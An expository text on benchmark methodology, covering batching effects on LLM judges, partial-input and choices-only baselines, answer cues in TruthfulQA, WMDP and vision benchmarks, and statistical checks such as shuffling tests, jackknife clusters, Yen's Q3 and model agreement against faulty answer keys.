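A model can also see other items during the test itself, because evaluators often save money by putting many items in one prompt and asking for all the answers together. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested how this affects the answers of five language models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether social-media comments were harmful, graded students' short answers and rated reviews. They judged 2,000 items per task, first one at a time and then in random batches of 25.

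When Xie and Alanwar regrouped the items into new batches, 11% to 22% of the decisions about harm and grades changed. Renaming the items or rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4%. Qwen3-4B marked one student's answer as correct when it graded the answer alone and in one batch, but as partly correct in two other batches.

Overall performance hardly moved. Compared with judging items alone, batching changed the AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010. Changes in individual decisions can cancel out in the total. If a model makes errors on 20% of items in each of two groupings, and they are the same items, no decisions change. If they are entirely different items, 40% of decisions change, although accuracy is still 80% both times. In general, the share of yes-or-no decisions that change is

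*e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*e*₁₂,

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the error rates in the two groupings and *e*₁₂ is the share of items that are wrong in both.

AUROC can also hide a shift in a model's scores in one direction, because it depends only on how the model ranks the items. Gemma-4 labelled 49% of comments harmful when it judged them one at a time and 31% when it judged them in batches, yet its AUROC was slightly higher in batches.

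The order of the other items had the largest effect, but the choice of items also mattered. When Xie and Alanwar took a majority vote over nine orders of each batch, 52% to 60% of the changes between groupings remained. They also edited the model's text just before it gave a verdict. Replacing its earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing the other items' text changed 9% to 26%.

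The effect was much smaller on reviews, where 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed, probably because most reviews are clearly positive or negative. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on the other two tasks. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. Evaluators can keep most of the savings by storing the model's processing of the shared instructions and reusing it for each item.

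### How two decisions become one

The batches in that study were random, so the items in a batch had no systematic link. A model given both items of an opposite-label pair can gain much more if it uses the fact that their answers must differ.

Model C from the earlier example has an item accuracy of 75% and a pair accuracy of 56%. This example assumes that it can answer a random half of the items reliably and guesses on the rest. If it saw both items of each pair and could use the fact that one was true and the other false, one reliable answer would be enough to get both right. It would have at least one reliable answer in 75% of pairs and guess correctly in half of the others, so both accuracies would rise to 87.5% without any new knowledge of the subject.

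In Kirin's corrected results, a probe applied to single replies labelled 54.9% of them correctly. When Kirin used the same probe's scores to pick the better reply in each pair, the choice was correct 60.8% of the time. Comparing the two scores removes the need to set a cutoff score for preferred replies.

### Matching captions to photographs

The same issue arises in Winoground, where the ordinary group score requires four correct comparisons between two captions and two photographs. Zhu and colleagues replaced these with a single choice between the two possible ways of matching captions to photographs. They add up a model's numbers for each way and choose the higher total. For example, a model might produce these numbers:

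| | Caption "a fire truck" | Caption "a truck fire" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a fire truck | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Photograph of a truck on fire | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The model gets no credit under the group score, because it gives the second caption a higher number with the wrong photograph (0.8) than with the right one (0.7). But it gets full credit under matching, because the correct matching has a total of 1.6 and the wrong one 1.4. The model rates the first photograph highly with any caption, but that preference adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect which matching the model chooses.

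Matching raised GPT-4.1's score from 69.75% to 91.38%, and that of SigLIP-B16, a much smaller model, from 10.25% to 67%. Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned SigLIP-B16 on the matchings it was most confident about, treating them as correct, and repeated this with progressively less confident ones. This procedure, *test-time matching*, raised its score to 72.5% without gold labels.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the group score had hidden the models' ability, and SigLIP-B16's results are good evidence for this. Its group score was below the chance level of 16.67%, but its matching score was well above the chance level of 50%. The model's similarity scores must therefore have contained information about the correct matching that the group score missed.

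The higher score may instead depend on information about how the test was built. The method relies on each caption belonging to exactly one of two photographs, which someone checking a single caption against a single photograph would not know. Part of the increase also comes from easier guessing. If a model solves some groups and guesses the rest, a matching score of 67% means it solves about 34% of them. With the same correction, GPT-4.1 improves only from about 64% to 83%.

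Zhu and colleagues also removed the groups and had SigLIP-B16 match all the photographs to all the captions at once. It matched 44.38% correctly on Winoground. A model that recognised the subject of every photograph but could not tell the two similar captions apart would get about half right, so this score is not evidence that SigLIP-B16 could use word order. On ColorSwap, a similar test, it scored 88% with or without the groups, which is much stronger evidence of ability. Even on ColorSwap, the method assumed that each photograph had its own caption.

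The matching scores are evidence that a model's numbers contain information about the correct matching, but not that the model can judge a single caption reliably. They also don't show that GPT-4.1 is better than people at Winoground, which Zhu and colleagues suggest it is, because the human score of 85.5% is an ordinary group score. People might also do better if they only had to choose between two complete matchings.

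## How much can a model score from part of an item alone?

An item can contain cues that reveal its answer even to a model that has never seen a related item. To measure how much these cues help, analysts run a partial-input baseline, in which they remove the question, the passage or the photograph and test a model on the rest. In one such baseline, BERT scored 71% when given the warrants without the claim or the reason.

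The analyst can train a new model on the shortened items or prompt an existing model with them. Training reveals cues that a model can learn from labelled examples of the same kind, while prompting reveals only cues that the model can already exploit. The analyst then compares the score with the chance level or, if some labels are more common than others, with the score for always choosing the most common label.

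### Classifiers that read only the second sentence

In 2018, two teams applied this method to natural language inference, the SNLI task of judging a hypothesis against a premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

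The cues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker read a photo caption and had to write one sentence for each label, and certain habits saved time. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The sentence that follows from it mentions "at least three people", the neutral sentence adds a motive, that she is providing for her family, and the contradiction contains "not". The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Length was also a cue, because half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

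Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and it beat always guessing the most common label on six. Two of their results show why the chance level matters. On a dataset about adding adjectives to sentences, the model scored 85.3%, the same as always guessing the most common label, so it had found no cue. On a dataset about the roles of people and things in events, it scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for the most common label and 80.6% for the best published model, which read both sentences.

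*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also scored highly when three language models, rather than crowd workers, wrote the data. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on another model's sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the language models leave similar cues in what they write.

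A dataset can contain cues even if a model scores near chance on partial input, because some cues involve the part the analyst removed. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the SNLI hypotheses that follow from their premise contain only words from that premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A classifier that never sees the premise cannot detect this overlap.

### TruthfulQA without the questions

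TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Models originally answered in their own words, and the benchmark included many paraphrases of right and wrong answers to help with grading. It also has a multiple-choice version, with one correct option and usually four or five wrong ones. Some of the wrong options are therefore paraphrases of one another.

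*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), by Alex Turner with Mark Kurzeja, describes two rules that often identify the correct option without the question. One is to discard any option that implies another. For example, four options say that a song is about smoking weed, drug use, smoking marijuana or the loss of childhood innocence. Weed and marijuana are the same thing, so neither option can be the only correct one, which leaves drug use and the loss of childhood innocence.

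The second rule is to choose the odd one out. In a question about what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake, most of the options describe an accident or a death, and the correct answer is the one option in which nothing happens.

Turner applied the rules by hand to 256 questions and found only 37 on which neither worked.

| Method, without seeing the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
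| Random guessing | 22.4% |
| Discard options that imply others, then guess | 57.1% |
| Always choose the odd one out | 73% |
| Apply both rules and guess from the smaller set that remains | 79.6% |
| The same, with Gemini 1.5 Pro applying the rules | 66.6% |

For comparison, GPT-4 scored about 60% at its release when it was shown the questions. The 79.6% may be slightly too high, because Turner later learned of a logical error in the hand labelling. The automated result is more reliable and is still three times chance.

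Kurzeja found an even simpler cue in HaluEval, a test of whether models can recognise invented answers. In its question-answering part, a rule that labels every answer longer than 27 characters as invented is right 93.3% of the time, while GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%.

In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) introduced a version with one correct and one wrong option, so there is no odd one out. They chose the wrong option by hand to express the misconception, and matched its length and format to the correct one where they could.

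They also compared models on the old and new versions. Nearly all models scored higher on the new one, so Evans and colleagues concluded that the extra options had not helped much and that old results were probably valid. This comparison can rule out heavy use of the odd-one-out rule but not moderate use, because blind guesses are right more often with two options. Suppose a model uses the rule, with 73% accuracy, on some of the questions it cannot answer and guesses blindly on the rest. It would still score higher on the new version unless it used the rule on more than about 55% of the questions it cannot answer.

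Other cues can remain after the format changes. *Judging by the Cover*, a later audit of TruthfulQA, found that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. If the openings of the two options were independent of each other, a model would score about 60% by picking the option that opens with a negation and guessing when both or neither do.

### The longest option in a test of hazardous knowledge

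WMDP is a multiple-choice test that researchers use to check whether a safeguard has kept hazardous knowledge out of a model. Each item has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part.

Three language models scored between 50.1% and 54.7% when given the biology options without the questions. All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 items correctly (31.8%), compared with about 20 if each had guessed at random. A model without knowledge of the subject can therefore score far above the 25% expected from guessing, which makes a safeguard look weaker than it is.

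O'Brien and colleagues reported results separately for the other 868 items, which are less guessable but still contain cues. The three models' overall scores imply that they got 27% to 34% of these items right from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on data with most of the relevant biology removed, and one of these scored 33.9% on the same items when it saw the questions as well as the options. Its nine points above chance could be knowledge, guessing or both, although this small model may be worse at exploiting cues than the three larger ones.

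The 405 guessable items also test knowledge to some extent. A model trained on unfiltered data scored 73.3% on them, and the model trained on data with biology texts filtered out scored 56.8%. This 16.5-point gap is larger than the 9.3-point gap on the other items. If models answered the guessable items only by using answer length or similar cues, filtering out biology texts should have made little difference.

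### Training a weak model on the test set

Prompting a model without the picture shows what it can guess now, but a model may learn more cues from training data that resemble the test. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that designers look for such cues before they release a benchmark. Their *test-set stress test* is cross-validation with a partial input:

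1. Split the test items at random into five folds.
2. Fine-tune Qwen2-7B, a small language model, on the questions, options and gold labels in four folds, without the images or videos.
3. Record the probability that it gives to the gold label of each multiple-choice item in the fifth fold. For numerical answers, record how close its answer is.
4. Repeat until every fold has been the fifth.

A model that did not train on an item then scores how guessable that item is, and the average of these scores measures how guessable the whole benchmark is. Subtracting the model's score before fine-tuning separates patterns in the test from knowledge the model already had.

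| Score without images or videos | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The largest gains are on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which use templates to ask about objects and spaces. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that offer them, and a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 questions that offer one.

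In an ordinary test without images, Qwen2-7B scored about 25% on both MMStar, whose questions were selected to require an image, and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. The difference between the benchmarks appeared only after fine-tuning, which added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

The stress test can also miss questions that a model can answer without the image. It showed little that could be learned from MMMU, a test of university subjects, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute this mostly to what GPT-4o learned in its original training. Results also depend on the set-up. The gain on CV-Bench varied from about 13 to 18 points between runs, and two versions of the stress test flagged largely different items.

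No tested model should see the gold labels that the stress test uses, but a developer can generate similar questions from the same templates and train a model on them. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 such questions about other scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. Much of the improvement with videos could therefore come from learning the answer patterns.

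Here too, each cluster should stay within one fold, because several VSI-Bench questions can share a scene. Brown and colleagues measured the effect of splitting scenes between folds, using a faster version of the test based on decision trees and hand-made features. This version scored 43.0 with random folds and 38.8 when all questions about a scene stayed in one fold. A baseline that uses only the frequency of answers to each type of question scores 34.0, so nearly half of the apparent advantage came from shared scenes. Keeping scenes together hardly changed the language model's gain, which fell from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting results for both kinds of fold, since the difference helps distinguish the effect of shared scenes from that of more general cues.

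### When the better item comes first

The order of the options can itself be a cue. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) audited a pilot version of their own TasteBench (unrelated to the TASTE benchmark of research proposals). It has 250 pairs of posters, brand designs, book covers and technical designs, and a model must pick the one in each pair that three experts preferred.

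Always choosing the first item scores 95.6%, because the preferred item came first in that share of the pairs. Randomly swapping the two items is an easy correction. On a subset of 107 pairs, it reduced the share with the preferred item first from 91.6% to 49.5%. A rule based only on telltale words in the filenames scores 91.2%, but this cue matters only if the model receives the filenames.

Wu and colleagues shuffled the pairs before testing five AI models, so the preferred item came first in about 47% of pairs. The models scored between 94.8% and 97.2%, which position cannot explain. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 95.6%, the same score that always choosing the first item gets on the unshuffled pairs. The same score on the pairs in their original order would not have been evidence of taste.

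But shuffling did not make the benchmark informative. All five models were right on every pair of books, brands and technical designs, and the experts were unanimous on all of them. Wu and colleagues conclude these pairs were too easy. The models differed only on the visual pairs, where they scored between 83.8% and 91.3%.

### Do models use the cues when they have the whole item?

A high partial-input score shows that a model can answer without the missing part, but not that it ignores that part when given the full item. A student who could guess an answer from the options may still read the question.

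Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models use the premise in inference items. They chose items that a simple model had labelled correctly, in most cases probably because of cues in the hypothesis. They rewrote the premise to change the gold label and left the hypothesis unchanged. In one item's original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, while in the hypothesis she rides it in a desert. In the edited premise, she rides the ox in the Sahara, so the hypothesis now follows.

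A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and be wrong. RoBERTa, trained on complete items with all the usual cues, was right on about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items, so it was evidently using the premise. But its accuracy was 91% on ordinary SNLI items, and only 42% on the edited items whose label had changed from neutral to "follows". Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines warning signs, which can suggest that a model is ignoring the context but cannot prove it.

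They tested one model on two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a similar test for multiple-choice questions from six existing commonsense datasets. They searched for pairs of questions in which the right answer to each was a wrong option in the other. Both questions in a pair can then offer the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", with a different one correct in each. A model that looks only at the options therefore cannot score above 50% on the resulting set of 820 questions.

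Twelve language models kept almost the same ranking on these questions as on the original datasets. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of examples in the prompt, so only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order. No model owed its rank mainly to guessing from the options. The stable ranking is weaker evidence about the level of the scores, because the order would also stay the same if every model gained equally from the cues.

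### Inferring the missing question

A model that answers without seeing the question may also be inferring it from the options, which is more sophisticated than following a cue. For example, four options about ways to repeat an experiment suggest a question about reliable results, and a model that guesses this question can answer it from knowledge.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy was significantly above that of always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have helped. Balepur and colleagues then tested three explanations:

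- **Memory.** They kept the question but left the options blank or replaced all of them with the right answer, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could beat chance. None did so by much.
- **Cues in single options.** They asked the models to judge each option separately. On ARC, a school science test, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the models did worse than when they saw all the options. They must have been comparing options as well.
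- **Inference.** They asked the models to write a question for the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was close to that of answering from the options directly.

They examined 50 ARC items that Llama 2 had answered correctly by the last method. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the question that Llama 2 had written, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. None had the same wording, which makes memorisation less likely.

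Newer models are better at answering from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC without the questions. In their written reasoning, three other models sometimes chose an option for a shallow reason, such as 1.5 being the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one.

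Balepur and colleagues treat this as "soft evidence", because a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. The contrast between 83% and 9% also has a simpler explanation. A question that matches the original nearly always leads to the right option, so matches should be rare among failures. A model that picked the right option from a shallow cue and then invented a question to fit it would also produce more matches than one that started from a wrong option.

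Whether inferring the missing part of an item is a flaw depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A model that reconstructs a science question and answers it has used some of the knowledge under test, but a model that answers a reading test without the passage has not shown that it can read the passage.

Pairs with the same options and different questions show whether a model uses the question when it has one. To find out whether a model without the question infers it or relies on a shallow cue, an analyst has to change the cue and leave the question just as easy to infer. Balepur and colleagues did this with an ARC item about the best way to demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, which is correct, and its reasoning included the observation that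 most of the other things belong in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle as the new odd one out. If it had inferred the question, it should have chosen the stove. An analyst would need to make many such edits to measure how often a model answers a benchmark's items in each way.

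## How do analysts find shared structure in a model's errors?

An analyst who has a model's result on every item can look for shared structure without writing any new items. The analysis needs a table with one row per item, giving the item's context, its gold label, the model's answer and whether that answer was right. The steps are:

1. Recover which items share a source, from the benchmark's metadata or from similarities in the text.
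2. Count how many items use each context.
3. For paired items, count the pairs in which the model got both items right, only one right (a *split* pair) or neither.
4. Compare these counts with the counts from random pairings of the same items.
5. Remove one cluster at a time and recalculate the score.
6. Read the model's answers in the clusters that moved the score most.

### Finding the items that belong together

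Many benchmarks record the passage, template or photograph behind each item, so analysts can group items by that field. If there is no such field, the wording of the items may still show which ones are related. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) found MMLU questions that nobody can answer because they refer to an earlier question in the original exam. The benchmark's compilers had separated these questions without recording that they belonged together.

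Software can also search for similar wording. *BLEU* counts the word sequences that two texts have in common, and *cosine similarity* compares lists of numbers that represent the texts. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) has a language model rate the similarity of two test questions' incidental content. The paper then compares all three measures with the dependence between people's answers to those questions. This comparison is necessary because questions can share a topic and many words without sharing errors.

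Counting how many items share each context shows how far one mistake can lower a model's score. Suppose a 100-item test has one passage with 20 items and 80 passages with one item each. Misreading the first passage can lower the score by 20 points, even though the test averages only 1.2 items per passage.

Analysts should also separate wrong answers from unreadable ones before counting errors. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMStar, whose questions were selected to require an image. GPT-5-nano gave no readable option letter in 10.3% of its answers, and in 67.5% when it received no image. Counting such answers as wrong would create clusters of errors that reflect formatting. An early version of the team's software also filled in model answers from the gold labels. After the team fixed this, the number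 of items on which all the models agreed on a wrong option rose elevenfold.

### A test with 40 pairs

Suppose a model answers 48 of 80 items correctly, an accuracy of 60%, and the items form 40 pairs. If errors are independent, the probability that the model gets exactly one item in a given pair right is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

| | Observed pairs | Expected if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
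| Both right | 9 | 14.4 |
| Split | 30 | 19.2 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6.4 |

If errors within a pair were independent, the number of split pairs would have a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.48 × 0.52), or about 3.2. The observed number is more than three standard deviations above the expected number. The within-pair error correlation φ is −0.56.

A shuffling test leads to the same conclusion without assuming that the model's true accuracy is exactly 60%. The analyst shuffles the 80 results, pairs them up again, counts the split pairs and repeats this thousands of times. The shuffled tests have 19.4 split pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Johnson and Marasović's counting formula gives an exact probability of about 1 in 2,300 that a shuffle has 30 or more split pairs.

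How to interpret the excess depends on the gold labels. If the pairs have opposite labels and each item has two options, the model gave the same answer to both items in 30 of the 40 pairs. It was probably relying on something the two items share or favoring one answer throughout.

If the pairs have the same label, the model changed its answer in 30 pairs although the edit should have made no difference. Careless or random answers would produce only about 19 split pairs, so the model is probably basing its answers on the edited part. For example, a model that answers "false" to any statement containing "not" would accept "the door is open" and reject "the door is not closed".

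### Choosing what to shuffle

When each pair has one true and one false item, the analyst can restrict the shuffle so that each true item gets a random false item as its partner. This can separate a general preference for one answer from an influence specific to each pair.

If the model got the true item right in all 30 split pairs, it got 39 of the 40 true items right but only nine of the false ones. Pairing true and false items at random would then also produce about 30 split pairs, so the excess disappears and the model tends to answer "true" whatever the pair is about. If it instead got the true item right in 15 split pairs and the false item right in the other 15, it got 24 of each kind right. Random pairing would then produce only about 19 split pairs. The excess remains, so something in each pair must be influencing both answers.

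The same precaution applies when one item in each pair is an edited version of the other. Edited items may be harder, which alone can produce many split pairs. Shuffling which edited item is paired with which original preserves this difference in difficulty.

Degtiarev and colleagues used a shuffle to interpret a partial-input baseline. On 20.2% of MMStar's questions, their three models had the same average accuracy with and without the image. Coincidence can explain most of these matches, so they are weak evidence that a fifth of the questions do not need their image. When the researchers shuffled the no-image results among the questions, an average of 17.0% still matched, which leaves only 3.2 percentage points to explain. Even those do not all represent questions that models can answer without the image, because every model was wrong both times on 164 of the 303 matching questions.

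None of their 999 shuffles reached 20.2%. They report a p-value of 0.001, from the formula (*g* + 1)/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of shuffles and *g* is the number that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. Adding 1 prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify.

### Removing one cluster at a time

A shuffle can show that items depend on one another, but not how much a particular context matters to the score. To find out, the analyst leaves out one cluster and recalculates accuracy on the rest, then puts it back and leaves out the next. Removing a cluster of *m* items from a test of *n* changes the score by

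*m*(*a* − *a*ₖ)/(*n* − *m*),

where *a* is the accuracy on the whole test and *a*ₖ the accuracy on the cluster. In the test with 81 passages, a model might get 60 of the 100 items right but only two of the 20 about the longest passage. Without that passage, its score is 58 out of 80, or 72.5%. Removing any other passage changes the score by less than one point.

The recalculated scores also give a standard error. With *K* clusters, the *jackknife* formula is

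SE² = ((*K* − 1)/*K*) × Σ (*a*₍ₖ₎ − *ā*)²,

where *a*₍ₖ₎ is the score without cluster *k* and *ā* is the average of these scores. For clusters of equal size, it gives nearly the same result as Miller's clustered formula. When items are comparisons between reused objects, the analyst removes an object together with every comparison it appears in.

Educational testers use a similar method on single questions. In *A diagnostic procedure to detect departures from local independence*, Edwards, Houts and Cai (2017) look for dependence between questions by removing one at a time and checking whether the estimates for the others stay stable. Degtiarev and colleagues removed models instead. The share of MMStar questions on which the image made no difference ranged from 20.2% to 34.4%, depending on which models they included. The excess over the shuffled results varied less, from 3.2 to 7.7 points.

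Removing a cluster of related questions is most informative when two models have close scores. If one model leads by two points and the lead disappears when analysts remove the questions about one passage, the lead depends on that passage. But a large change in scores does not show that the questions are faulty, and dropping them from the published score for that reason would let analysts choose their results.

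Reading the answers may reveal why errors cluster. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Truong and colleagues found that the automatic grader for one question accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A model that always writes prices with two decimals could lose points on every such question, so its errors would cluster even though the questions share no text. In another benchmark, AIR-Bench, a prompt used slang to ask for a story about a "bird", meaning a woman. Models that took "bird" literally scored better because the prompt was testing for harmful stereotypes.

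### Comparing items across many models

An analyst can use results from many models to check items that have no known partner. Truong and colleagues arrange the results in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each item, and calculate two kinds of statistic. *Inter-item correlation* measures whether the models that get one item right also tend to get another right. *Item–total correlation* measures whether the models that get an item right also tend to have high total scores.

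Both should be positive under an assumption that most benchmark users make without stating it, that the total score captures everything the results reveal about a model's ability. Truong and colleagues show that, if a model's answers are also independent once its ability is fixed, the results must follow the *Rasch model*:

P(right) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − *z*)),

where θ is the model's ability and *z* the item's difficulty. A higher θ raises the probability of a right answer on every item. Any two items therefore have a covariance of zero or more across models, since ability pushes both in the same direction. If strong models tend to miss an item that weak models get right, either the item is unusual or the assumption is false.

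They applied this to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. They ranked the items by their average correlation with all the others and gave the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark to reviewers. In the best case, 84% of these items had a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or a grading error. On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed.

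To interpret a hit rate, analysts need to know how many faults a random selection would contain. Truong and colleagues found that about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were invalid, nearly all because of the grader. At that rate, a random review of 50 questions would have found about 15 faults. Such faults can change rankings a great deal because they affect some models more than others. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on GSM8K after the earlier revision.

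The method became more accurate as Truong and colleagues added models, especially ones from different developers. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

Shared context breaks one of the method's assumptions. In an opposite-label pair, models that lean towards "true" will get one item right, and models that lean towards "false" will get the other right. The two items can then correlate negatively even though neither is faulty. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark that tests several skills can also produce negative correlations. Averaging an item's correlations over the whole benchmark may hide a strong correlation with one other item, so an analyst looking for shared structure has to examine individual pairs.

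### Yen's Q3

Two items can have a positive correlation just because able models tend to get both right. Educational testers remove this effect with a statistic called *Q3*, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. They fit a statistical model of ability and difficulty, such as the Rasch model, and use it to predict the probability that each test-taker answers each item correctly. The *residual* is the observed result, scored 1 or 0, minus that probability. If a student has a 70% chance of answering an item correctly, the residual is 0.3 for a right answer and −0.7 for a wrong one. Q3 is the correlation between the residuals of two items across all test-takers.

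Testers often examine pairs with a Q3 above 0.2. Some instead look for values more than 0.2 above the average, as *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* does. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) found a Q3 of 0.51 between two questions in an astronomy test. The second question built on the first, so a student who knew the first answer was more likely to get the second right. The study stresses that a high Q3 does not make a question bad.

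Negative values also matter when a benchmark contains opposite-label pairs, because models may lean towards different answers. In *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), two pairs of questions had values of 0.24 and −0.23. The researchers dismissed the negative value, partly because of its sign and partly because of the questions' content. Dismissing a negative value this way may be reasonable for a test of unrelated questions, but not for a benchmark of mirrored statements.

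*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applied Q3 to language models. On ARC and HellaSwag, the average Q3 was close to zero, but about 1% of item pairs exceeded 0.20, probably because the items shared templates. The study had results from thousands of models, though many belonged to the same families.

With fewer models, chance alone produces many high Q3 values. For two unrelated items and *M* independent models, the standard deviation of Q3 is about 1/√*M*. With 71 models this is 0.12, so about 5% of unrelated pairs will exceed 0.2. A benchmark of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, so more than 20,000 would look suspicious purely by chance.

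### When models agree against the answer key

Errors can also coincide because the gold label is wrong. If many models choose the same option and that option differs from the gold label, the label is worth rechecking.

In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published a preprint that applies this idea to MMLU. They ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models agreed on an answer that contradicted the key. Yue and Vance could resolve 63 of these, and the key was wrong in all 63.

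One question asks what happens to net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone in the United States buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because imports are not part of domestic production.

The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 resolved cases. In one of the remaining two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, experts chose a third option. Correcting the 61 keys would raise all twelve scores by 1.1 points but could not change the models' ranking, because they all gave the same answers on these questions.

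The method would have missed 51 (60%) of the 85 wrong answer keys that an earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected in the same set of questions. The twelve models unanimously contradicted only the other 34. A single model that chooses the official answer breaks the agreement, and it may choose that answer because it has memorised the key. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, treats "correct" answers to faulty questions as possible evidence of memorisation. It estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, including unclear wording.

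Requiring less agreement among models flags more questions, but not all of them have wrong keys. *From Small to Large* (2026) studied twelve models on medical questions. On 94 questions, no model gave the official answer and at least eight agreed on another. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, objected to 59 of these, and a second reviewer agreed despite being told to defend the key. Among all 107 questions that every model missed, the two reviewers rejected 65. Only 18 of those 65 had a plainly wrong key, while 46 were ambiguous or had another equally good answer. The reviewers found no faults in 60 questions that every model had answered correctly, which suggests that the auditor was not objecting indiscriminately. But an AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the models, so its verdicts are weaker evidence than those of human experts.

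Models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. When two of the models tested by Degtiarev and colleagues were both wrong about an MMStar question, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. After shuffling, this figure was 26% to 27%. The team found 134 questions on which every readable answer was the same wrong option, but treats them only as candidates for human review. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) gives the same warning. Its hand check of three questions from GPQA-Diamond, a science test, found evidence of a wrong label in only one.

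### Can the items separate rival answering rules?

An analyst can check some of a benchmark's structure before running any model by writing down several rules a model might follow and working out how each would score. If two rules give the same answer on every item, no result on the benchmark can show which one a model uses.

A true-or-false test might include three versions of each statement: an original, an edit that changes the gold label and an edit that leaves the label unchanged. The table shows three rules that all give the correct answer for the original.

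| Answering rule | Original | Edit that changes the label | Edit that keeps the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the meaning | Right | Right | Right |
| Repeat the original answer | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Switch the answer after any edit | Right | Right | Wrong |

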